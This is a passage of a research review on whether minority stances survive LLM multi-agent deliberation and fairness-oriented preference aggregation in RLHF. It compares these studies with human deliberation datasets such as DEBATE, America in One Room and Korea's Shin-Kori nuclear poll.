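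The evidence is strongest for the visibility of the earlier answer. In the Korean study, adding one line to the first speaking turn that told agents which side they had chosen cut the share that changed sides from 40–49% to 0–15%. Hiding the agents' own turns before the private question raised the share again, from 15% to 65% for GPT-6-luna but only from 0% to 14% for GPT-6-sol. The added line said "You support" that side, so agents may have read it as an instruction rather than a reminder. The members in Qian's debates could see their own initial answers throughout, but no line told them to support a side.

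In a separate test on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, the Korean study also varied the source given for an argument. Each agent read the same statement opposing its current position, with different source labels. GPT-6-sol agents adopted the statement's side 92.6% of the time when it was labeled as their own last turn, but 18.1% when it was labeled as another participant's. An agent that reads its own earlier answer beside a peer's objection may therefore give much more weight to its own text.

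Group size may also matter. A lone dissenter among five agents faces up to four opponents, while no member in the newer debates faced more than two. Three-member debates didn't produce extra change, which gives some reason to doubt that the number of opponents explains the whole gap, but this doesn't show what would happen with four opponents.

The way each study collected the final answer could also have widened the gap. Baltaji and colleagues asked a fresh question and told the agent to "think step by step", which encourages it to reconsider. In Qian's prompt, members read that their position could remain the same, followed by the instruction "do not change it merely because you were asked to report it". Asking a fresh question also adds the ordinary inconsistency that Hao and colleagues measured.

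To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to keep the questions and starting answers fixed and vary the other features independently. The test maker could ask one recent model each question many times without a persona, keep the questions on which its answer varies, and group one agent that gave one answer with four that gave the other. In half of the groups, the agents would also have national personas, chosen so that their private starting answers were the same. Qwen's initial probability of 45.9% suggests that at least some models would produce dissenters without personas.

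Within each half, the test maker would either show or hide the agents' earlier answers, and would collect the final answer either with the last reply or through a separate private question. Together with the split into halves, these choices give eight conditions, each of which needs a control without discussion. Hiding an earlier answer also requires removing the agent's own turns from the final prompt, since they would reveal it. Repeating the experiment with an older model, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo if it is still available, would show how much the model matters. Repeating it with one dissenter against two other agents would show the effect of group size.

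If agents without personas kept their answers about 95% of the time when they could see them but only about half the time when they couldn't, seeing them would explain most of the newer study's high retention. If they kept about 95% of their answers in both cases while agents with personas still changed theirs, the personas would be the more likely cause. If a difference appeared only with the separate private question, that would suggest the measurement caused it.

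## Survey groups in fair preference training

A minority stance can also disappear without any discussion when developers combine the preferences of several groups to train a single model. Two studies by Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki used the question banks to look for a fair way to combine these preferences. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treated countries as the groups, and a follow-up, *APPA* (2026), added American subgroups from OpinionQA.

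### From survey answers to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, adjusts a model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The reward is a number that rates an answer, and it usually comes from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Because this second model normally merges everybody's choices, a group with unusual preferences has little influence on it.

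Srewa and colleagues first trained the model on the most common answer to each question. In each later round, a central server had the model answer a batch of survey questions, either by giving a probability for every option or by ranking the options. The server sent these answers to all the groups, and each group returned its own reward for each answer. The groups never shared their survey data, an arrangement known as federated learning.

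Calculating a group's reward requires the group's answer distribution for the question. The survey often lacks this because most countries answered only some of the questions. A small model called PluralLLM therefore predicts the distribution, p_g, from a few of the group's answers to other questions. One version of the group's reward, r_g, is OpinionQA's alignment score for that question, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the Wasserstein distance between p_g and the answer of the model being trained grows. If that model gives "support" a probability of 50% on a two-option question and 80% of the group support the policy, the reward is 0.7. For GlobalOpinionQA, Srewa and colleagues replaced the Wasserstein distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance defined earlier. For rankings they used the Borda score, which gives more credit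 for the top places. With four options, correct first, second, third and fourth places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, out of a total of 10.

The server then merges the groups' rewards into one number for each answer. The training algorithm uses that number to change the model in small steps and penalizes changes that move it far from its starting version.

The model must pick the options "a typical group is more likely to choose", with no group named in the prompt, so it gives one answer that every group scores. The training therefore pushes the model toward a compromise and doesn't teach it to answer differently for different groups.

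### What each rule does with three groups

The simplest ways to merge the rewards are to take their average, their minimum or their maximum. In the invented example below, three groups score two answers to a yes-or-no question about a policy. The first answer gives "support" a probability of 50%, and the second gives it 70%.

| | Share of population | Support the policy | Reward for 50% | Reward for 70% |
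|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Group B | 30% | 70% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Group C | 10% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average rule | | | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Minimum rule | | | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Maximum rule | | | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive rule | | | 0.26 | 0.21 |

If the model moves from 50% to 70%, the average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.80, while the smallest group's reward falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The best answer is 70% under the average rule and 50% under the minimum rule, since 50% is equally far from group A's and group C's figures. The maximum rule counts only the best-served group's reward, so 70%, 80% and 20% score equally well because each matches one group exactly.

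None of these rules accounts for population. Group C loses under the average rule because two groups disagree with it, regardless of their size. The result therefore depends on how the test maker divides people into groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion changes.

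The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far. In APPA, the server keeps a running record h_g for each group, made up of 80% of the old record and 20% of the group's latest average reward. The weight of group g is

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ exp((1 − h_k)/0.1),

where the sum runs over all groups k. A group whose record is 0.2 below another's gets about 7.4 times its weight. The combined reward for N groups is

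R = log[(1/N) Σ exp(α_g r_g)].

The table assumes records of 0.8 for groups A and B and 0.6 for group C, which gives C 79% of the weight. The adaptive rule then ranks the 50% answer first. Its values are on a different scale from the others, which doesn't matter because training standardises the rewards in each batch.

Group C gets this protection only after it has fallen behind. When the groups' records are equal, the adaptive rule gives the 50% answer 0.24 and the 70% answer 0.27, so it encourages the same move as the average rule. The preference reverses only when C's record trails the others by about 0.06. Once C is far behind, the rule can overshoot. With the weights used in the table, it would favour an answer with 20% support even more, and would keep pulling the model towards C until C's record improved.

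A fairness index decides when the adaptive formula applies. For a batch X of questions, it is

FI = (1/|X|) Σ 1 / (1 + (σ_q/μ_q)²),

where μ_q is the mean of the groups' rewards on question q and σ_q is their standard deviation. It equals 1 when all groups give the same reward. The 50% answer scores 0.996 and the 70% answer 0.932. The 2025 evaluation switched to plain averaging whenever the index reached 0.9, so a batch of answers like the second would have counted as fair enough. APPA raised the threshold to 0.99.

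### The 2025 evaluation with countries as groups

Srewa and colleagues tested all four rules on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and treated each available country as a group. Their 2,554 questions are nearly all of GlobalOpinionQA, so some must come from the World Values Survey, although the paper describes the data as Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys.

When the model predicted distributions and was trained on the Wasserstein reward, the choice of rule made little difference. The average, minimum and adaptive rules all gave a mean distance of 0.05 from the countries' distributions, and a distance of 0.06 for the worst-served country. The maximum rule lowered the mean to 0.03, but the distance for the worst-served country was 0.07.

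The rules differed more when the model ranked the options and trained on the Borda score.

| Rule | Fairness index | Average country | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best fairness index and the best average score, but plain averaging had a slightly better score for the worst-off country. The paper's discussion lists the adaptive rule's worst-country score as about 0.61, but the results table lists that figure as the average.

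Srewa and colleagues caution that the Pew data "may be relatively conducive to cross-group alignment", and that data with more conflict between groups would be a stronger test. If most countries give similar answers to most questions, one shared answer can satisfy nearly all of them under any rule, and the test provides little evidence about what happens to a country that disagrees.

### APPA on both question banks

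The 2026 study compared the average, minimum and adaptive rules on Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. It trained the models on 80% of the questions in each bank and tested them on the remaining 20%.

APPA had the highest average and worst-group scores for predicting distributions in five of the six combinations of model and bank. For Gemma on GlobalOpinionQA, APPA averaged 0.861 across countries and scored 0.843 for the worst-served country, compared with 0.839 and 0.812 under the average rule. The exception was Qwen on OpinionQA, where the minimum rule had a higher average than APPA (0.823 against 0.780).

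Ranking gave less consistent results, as Gemma's Borda scores show.

| | GlobalOpinionQA, average | GlobalOpinionQA, worst | OpinionQA, average | OpinionQA, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.461 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.255 |
| Trained on the most common answers | 0.339 | 0.329 | 0.471 | 0.318 |
| Average rule | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.518 | 0.309 |
| Minimum rule | 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.312 |
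| APPA | 0.511 | 0.461 | 0.503 | 0.315 |

The paper's headline claim, an improvement of up to 28% for the worst-served group, matches the rise from 0.359 under the average rule to 0.461 under APPA. But the average rule is a weak comparison here because it lowered the worst country's score from the original model's 0.434 to 0.359, while raising the average slightly. This is much the same pattern as in the three-group example, although the worst-served country may differ between the two models. APPA's worst-country score is only about 6% higher than the original model's.

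For the American groups, the worst score after APPA was no better than after training on the most common answers (0.315 against 0.318), and the same was true with Qwen. But with Llama, all three rules helped the worst-served group, and the minimum rule helped it most. The study reports no margins of error for these scores, so the smallest differences may be noise.

It is also unclear which groups are served worst, because Srewa and colleagues show separate scores for only eight groups from each bank. The countries are Nigeria, Argentina, Egypt, Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and India. The American groups are Protestants, conservatives, men, people with incomes above $100,000, Southerners, white people, people who didn't finish high school, and Republicans. With Gemma, all 16 score above their bank's average on the distribution task, so the worst-served group isn't among them.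 Most of the American groups are also large, so they are not the ones most at risk of being outvoted.

### What a high score can hide

The worst-group score is the lowest of the groups' average rewards across all test questions. A country that agrees with the others on 90 questions and earns 0.9 on each, but dissents on ten and earns only 0.4 on each, would score 0.85. That is higher than the score of the worst-served country under APPA, even though the model failed this country on every question where it dissented.

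The fairness index is calculated separately for each question, but it can't detect this failure if the model misrepresents every group by a similar amount. On the question about democracy and a strong economy, a model that gave the economy 62% would receive Wasserstein rewards of 0.79 for the United States, 0.87 for Turkey and 0.79 for Russia, for a fairness index of 0.998. That model would still favour the economy, which only about 41% of Americans chose.

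Dissent within a group is even easier to lose. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a subgroup that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. If the answers are ordered, the reward is 0.95, well above the averages that APPA reached, even though the model has dropped an answer that 10% of the subgroup chose. Rankings preserve even less, since a 51–49 split and a 95–5 split produce the same ranking.

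A model can also match a country's average while being wrong about every subgroup in it. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, a model swaps the results for two equally large subgroups, 80% and 20%, and still matches the overall 50%.

A low error can also hide the loss of differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) took real answers from six countries to six World Values Survey questions and replaced each country's distribution with the six-country average. This removed every difference between the countries, but the error was only 9.3% of the median error in the language-model simulations they tested. They propose measuring how far the simulated countries' distributions lie from their shared average, as a percentage of the same distance in the human data. In their simulations, the personas with the most detailed profiles usually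 had the smallest errors but kept only 14% to 59% of the human differences. They assigned traits to these profiles without regard to country, which may explain part of the loss. By the same measure, a model trained with APPA's prompt would keep 0%, because it gives every country the same answer.

The targets add further uncertainty. Both studies score the model against PluralLLM's predictions, including on the test questions, so a high score shows agreement with what PluralLLM predicts for a group. If PluralLLM underestimates a group's dissent, training will reward the model for doing the same.

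Wu and Bodhwani therefore class APPA as work on fairness in aggregation, separate from methods that aim to represent the range or frequency of people's views. They warn that improving the worst-served group's score may not preserve disagreement. To measure whether minority stances survive such training, a test maker could take questions on which a subgroup dissents and compare the probability that the model gives that subgroup's leading answer before and after training. In the three-group example, group C's leading answer is to oppose the policy, and the probability of that answer falls from 50% to 30% when the average reward rises.

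## Sources that record people's reasons and discussions

Several smaller data sets record people's reasons, or their answers before and after a discussion. A test maker can use them to write an agent's stance or to find out how often real people keep their stance after a discussion.

### Opinions in people's own words

DeliberationBank, the data set behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, has 3,000 written opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. A separate group of 300 people in the United States answered each question. Five questions are about whether people support or oppose something, such as tariffs, and five are open-ended, such as how AI changes people's lives.

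Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and 4,500 new participants each judged one. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policy decisions. The data set therefore includes another 4,500 opinions, each with its writer's ratings of a summary.

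The researchers tested two definitions of a minority opinion on the further 2,000 opinions about tariffs and AI described earlier. The self-reported definition covers the writers who felt outnumbered, while the outlier definition depends only on the text. A small language model turned each opinion into 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings lay close together. The researchers divided the tariff opinions into positive, negative and neutral, and the AI opinions into eight topics. Within each division, they calculated a local outlier factor for every opinion x:

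LOF(x) = (1/20) Σ d(y) / d(x).

The sum runs over the 20 opinions y nearest to x, and d measures how densely other opinions surround a point. A value near 1 means that x's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', and a value of 2 means that its neighbours' surroundings are on average twice as dense as its own. On tariffs, the 10% of opinions with the highest values in each division counted as minority opinions.

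Neither definition picks out a position that few people hold. Because the outlier definition takes a tenth of every division, it includes people on the larger side who argue for it in an unusual way and leaves out typical members of the smaller side. One outlier wrote that tariffs help restart public conversations about race. Under the self-reported definition, the minority includes someone who was unsure what tariffs would do, even though many others were also unsure. A test maker looking for a minority stance should start with the positive, negative and neutral labels, count the responses to find the rarer position, and then choose typical or unusual reasons from it.

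The small overlap between the 108 outliers and the people who felt outnumbered may be little more than chance. If the paper's "intersection rate" is a share of all 1,000 tariff opinions, about 110 people felt outnumbered, and about 18 of them were also outliers. Chance alone would put about 12 people in both groups.

Summaries represented both kinds of minority opinion less well than other opinions. Outliers scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. The gap for people who felt outnumbered was larger than the gap for outliers on tariffs and smaller on AI. These scores come from DeliberationJudge, a model trained on the human ratings. Its scores correlate only moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model). It may also underrate unusual opinions because few appeared in its training data, and the control with randomly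 chosen opinions can't rule this out. Asking people who hold such opinions to rate the summaries would test for this.

### People's answers before and after a discussion

Participants in DeliberationBank didn't read each other's opinions, so the dataset can't show how people respond to disagreement. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) put 2,832 people in the United States into 708 groups of four and gave each group one statement to discuss. Participants first rated the statement privately on a six-point scale from "certainly disagree" to "certainly agree" and wrote down their reasons. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of their group, so that everyone talked to everyone else. They then rated the statement privately again, with reasons. The total number of messages is 30,707 in the paper's tables but 36,383 in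 its abstract.

Of the 107 statements, 100 come from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, the two sources of GlobalOpinionQA. Chuang and colleagues chose questions on which Americans' answers were especially evenly spread and turned them into statements such as "Euthanasia can be justified." A test maker can therefore look up how countries differ on some of these issues and read how Americans argued about them. The survey percentages don't apply exactly to the statements, because the wording has changed and people tend to agree with agree-or-disagree statements.

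The rating scale has no midpoint, so a test maker can count how each group split at the start. If a statement divides participants between 50–50 and 70–30, about half of randomly formed groups of four will split three to one. The 565 groups that discussed survey statements would then include about 280 lone dissenters, enough to estimate a human retention rate to within about 6 percentage points. There would be fewer than three dissenters per statement, too few to estimate a separate rate for each.

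Two features of the design could make human dissent seem more persistent than it would be in other settings. A lone dissenter never faced three opponents at once, because every conversation was between two people. Chuang and colleagues also kept only groups in which all four members finished and wrote something relevant in every phase, which excludes any group where an outnumbered member stopped contributing.

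They report how far each group's opinions spread rather than what happened to its dissenters. The measure is the change in the standard deviation (SD) of the members' ratings:

ΔSD = SD after discussion − SD before discussion.

For the human groups, the average was close to zero in both public posts and private ratings. But this measure can't replace a retention rate. If three members move from +2.5 to +0.5 and one moves from −2.5 to −0.5, the spread falls by four-fifths although nobody has changed sides. If the dissenter and a majority member swap positions, the spread doesn't change at all.

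America in One Room, a deliberative poll from 2019, shows how much individual people can change their opinions. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses it and answers again. NORC recruited the 526 participants, all registered voters, from a random sample of addresses. They met in moderated small groups and questioned competing experts. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared the participants' answers with those of 526 personas, each with the same 13 demographic traits as one participant. The comparison used 72 of the survey's 107 questions, all answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Of those 72 questions, 47 were about policy, and the table shows how often answers to them changed.

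| | Same answer as before | Moved three points or more |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33.4% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.2% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.7% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.8% | 2.8% |

People made large shifts about ten times as often as GPT-5.1's personas did, but the average policy shifts of the two groups differed by only 0.04 points, so a test maker who compared averages would miss the difference. Some of the human movement is probably ordinary inconsistency between two rounds of a survey, and the comparison has no control group that answered twice without deliberating. The other models answered only a 20-question subset, three of them with 100 personas.

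The poll's data are public, so a test maker can find the minority side of each policy question and count how many of its members stayed on it. The test maker would have to decide how to classify people who answered 5, the midpoint. The survey answers don't include reasons, but the 13 traits allow much finer subgroups than a single party or age band.

### Simulated opinion change

Both studies also modeled agents on their participants, but neither set of agents changed as the people had. Chuang and colleagues gave each agent a participant's demographic details, first private rating, written reasons and first post. Opinions converged much more in groups of these agents than in the human groups.

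The convergence result comes from the seven statements that were not taken from opinion surveys, each of which has a known scientific answer. One is that the position of the planets at birth can influence personality. A model that has learned the scientific answer may drift towards it without pressure from other agents, so the result is weaker evidence about questions of value such as euthanasia.

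The agents' errors also grew as a conversation went on without people. When GPT-5-mini wrote the next message in a real human conversation about these seven statements, the stance it expressed was on average 1.04 points from the participant's, on a scale where neighbouring answers are one point apart. When agents wrote almost the whole conversation, the gap was 1.28. Training a small Llama model on human messages reduced its gap in full conversations from 1.68 to 1.36 on statements it hadn't seen in training. Its groups' convergence also came much closer to the human level, although Chuang and colleagues still list some excess convergence among the remaining differences from people.

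In Wali and Tayyab's main test, personas answer the survey, read a balanced briefing and answer again without any discussion, so their differences from the human participants may partly reflect the missing conversations. The largest differences were on five statements about supporters of the opposing party. The table gives the average change in agreement.

| Statement about the other side | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
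|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons, but there are better ones | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Published average | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average with the fourth statement reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

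People became less hostile to the other party, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. Wali and Tayyab conclude that Gemini, Claude and Llama exaggerated the human change by a factor of five to seven. But in their average, they count agreement with the fourth statement as hostile, although it is the only friendly statement. Reversing that statement's sign, as in the last row, reduces Gemini's exaggeration to a factor of about two, though GPT-5.1's personas still become more hostile.

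In another condition, the personas read encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess instead of the briefing. Both GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas became less hostile by 0.75 points on the published average. Wali and Tayyab take this as evidence that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility. It also means that more than half of Gemini's change after the real briefing may have had nothing to do with the briefing's arguments. A deliberation test could include a similar control in which groups read an irrelevant conversation of equal length.

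Adding other agents' replies to the briefing made GPT-5.1 more lifelike, reducing its average change from +0.50 to +0.17, but nearly tripled Gemini's exaggeration.

### One seat for each viewpoint

In Flechtner's pilot with personas, real people supplied the range of viewpoints, but a model wrote the arguments. The five clusters for each topic came from assembly members' ratings of a list of statements, such as one about limiting private insurers' influence on Swiss healthcare. For each cluster, Flechtner took the five statements on which the cluster's average rating differed most from the whole assembly's, and a language model turned them into a profile of six to eight sentences with no demographic details.

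A second model then read the profile and tried to pick those five statements from the full list. Flechtner accepted a profile if this model found at least three of them and correctly inferred whether the cluster rated each one high or low. Getting an acceptable profile took about six attempts per cluster on average.

Unlike demographic labels, clusters can separate two people of the same age and party who disagree. With one profile per agent, every group included every viewpoint, but the clusters varied greatly in size.

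| Assembly topic | Members | Members in each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 29 | 14, 10, 2, 2, 1 |
| A bridge in Fremantle, Australia | 41 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 7 |
| Swiss healthcare | 56 | 21, 12, 11, 11, 1 |

In the energy groups, a viewpoint held by one person had as many seats as a viewpoint shared by 14. This helps rare arguments get heard, but it leaves the group without a numerical majority unless several profiles lead to the same policy. To test whether four agents can silence one, a test maker would first have to check the agents' policy rankings, then group four profiles that favor the same policy with one that favors another.

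The profiles may also exaggerate disagreement, because the instructions present any difference from the assembly's average as an absolute rating. If members rated a statement 9 out of 10 on average and one cluster gave it 7, the profile writer would read that the cluster "rates very low" a statement it supports. This may partly explain why the agents started further apart than the human members did.

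Flechtner measures the result with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. For every pair of members i and j, it compares the correlation between their ratings of the statements, c, with the correlation between their rankings of the policies, p:

DRI = 1 − (2/n) Σ |c_ij − p_ij|,

where n is the number of pairs. If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 but their policy rankings only 0.2, the index is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. If both correlations are −0.5, it reaches its maximum of 1, because the two people's disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about the considerations.

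In the twelve human assemblies, the index rose by an average of 0.099. Agents without profiles gained 0.029 when their instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation, and the pilot found no reliable change for agents with profiles. These figures can't show whether participants kept minority stances, since the index is 1 both when everyone agrees on everything and when disagreement is perfectly consistent. A test maker would have to count separately how many agents kept their first-choice policy. The study's standard closing survey shows agents their earlier ratings and rankings, which may have kept many answers from changing.

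### A Korean panel on two nuclear reactors

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* uses disputes that American surveys would rarely cover, such as whether to help young families by relaxing income limits on housing loans or by reserving more new homes for them. Its eight questions come from a 2025 survey of 3,008 Koreans on the environment and a survey of 2,800 Koreans on low birth rates, so its minority stances are those held by a minority of Koreans. The researchers reduced each question to two positions and published the share of respondents who held each one, broken down by traits such as sex, age, education and region.

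The 640 personas often failed to supply those stances. About 39% of Koreans would rather raise parental-leave benefits than promote flexible working, but so few personas agreed that the researchers couldn't fill three of a group's six seats with them. Personas of the same sex, age, education and region also gave answers that were too alike. On the original versions of three environmental questions, two real respondents who matched on these traits chose the same first and second answers 4% to 8% of the time, while two matching personas did so 46% to 47% of the time.

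The persona problem also appears in the United States, so Korea doesn't seem to have caused it. When the researchers compared 256 American personas with Pew results on five questions, the answers of the main model, GPT-6-sol, differed from the human shares by an average of 33 points, compared with 31 points in Korea.

The starting split often had little effect on the result of the discussions. With GPT-6-sol, groups that began unanimous for one position, unanimous for the other or evenly divided reached similar results on six of seven questions. On one question about childcare and education, groups of GPT-6-luna agents that began unanimously on one side ended unanimously on the other. Since a stance can win with no initial supporters, a final majority for a minority stance is poor evidence that its holders persuaded anyone.

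The study's most useful human record is South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it studied the materials, and after a three-day session. Among people who had chosen a side, stopping was the minority stance throughout, and support for finishing the reactors barely changed.

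The undecided share changed much more, falling from 35.8% of the panel in the first survey to 3.3% in the last. As a result, support for stopping rose from about 28% to 39% of the whole panel, and support for finishing from about 37% to 57%. A test maker who left out undecided people would see almost no change, even though roughly a third of the panel made up their minds between the two surveys.

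The researchers built 498 agents for each model from first-survey records, which list a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation, party and answer but no reasons. In the main test, the agents didn't see the recorded answer. They read short summaries of both sides and then discussed the issue in groups of six for three rounds. In a control, as in the study's other discussions, the agents wrote alone. The table shows support for finishing the reactors among those who chose a side.

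| | At the start | After the materials | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

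All six models ended with a majority for stopping the reactors, which was the minority stance among humans. The other agents' arguments probably weren't the main cause, because agents that wrote alone also reached a majority for stopping, with figures at most nine points away. A researcher who looked only at the final vote would miss this and conclude that the human minority's stance had survived the discussion and won.

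Agents were also persuaded less often by one another than by anonymous text. In the test of source labels described earlier, GPT-6-sol agents adopted an opposing statement's side 74.5% of the time when the statement had no label, about four times as often as when it was attributed to another participant. The difference was in the same direction for all six models.

A model may already know the result of a famous poll. All six models correctly said that the real panel had recommended finishing the reactors. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel, so this knowledge doesn't explain the mismatch.

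The real panel had expert presentations and three days of discussion, while the agents had two short summaries and three turns each, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of discussion. The organisers released individual records only for the first survey, so a test maker can see that the minority stance persisted in the panel as a whole, but not how many of its original supporters kept it.

### Fewer topics, mostly American

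Sources that record reasons or before-and-after answers have narrower coverage than the question banks. DEBATE has the most topics of these sources, but its 107 statements are only about 4% as many as the questions in GlobalOpinionQA. DeliberationBank has ten questions, and the Korean poll has one. Like OpinionQA, DeliberationBank, DEBATE and America in One Room are limited to the United States, and none of the sources of human discussion covers Africa or Latin America in any depth.

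| Source | Reasons | Subgroup detail | Before and after | Questions | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | None | 12 traits, with respondent-level data from Pew | No | 1,498 | United States |
| GlobalOpinionQA | None | None in the file, only country averages | No | 2,556 | Dozens, unevenly covered |
| DeliberationBank | Written opinions | Whether writers felt outnumbered, on two questions | No | 10 | United States |
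| DEBATE | Written reasons and chat messages | 11 traits, including politics and religiosity | Yes, for each person | 107 | United States |
| America in One Room, as used by Wali and Tayyab | None in the survey answers | 13 traits | Yes, for each person | 72 | United States |
| Citizens' assemblies, as used by Flechtner | Ratings of prepared statements | Clusters of viewpoints, on three topics | Yes | 12 topics, each with many statements | Several, including Australia, Switzerland and Sweden |
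| Korean national surveys | None | Three or four traits | No | 8 | South Korea |
| Shin-Kori deliberative poll | None in the released records | Five traits, first survey only | Yes, for the panel as a whole | 1 | South Korea |
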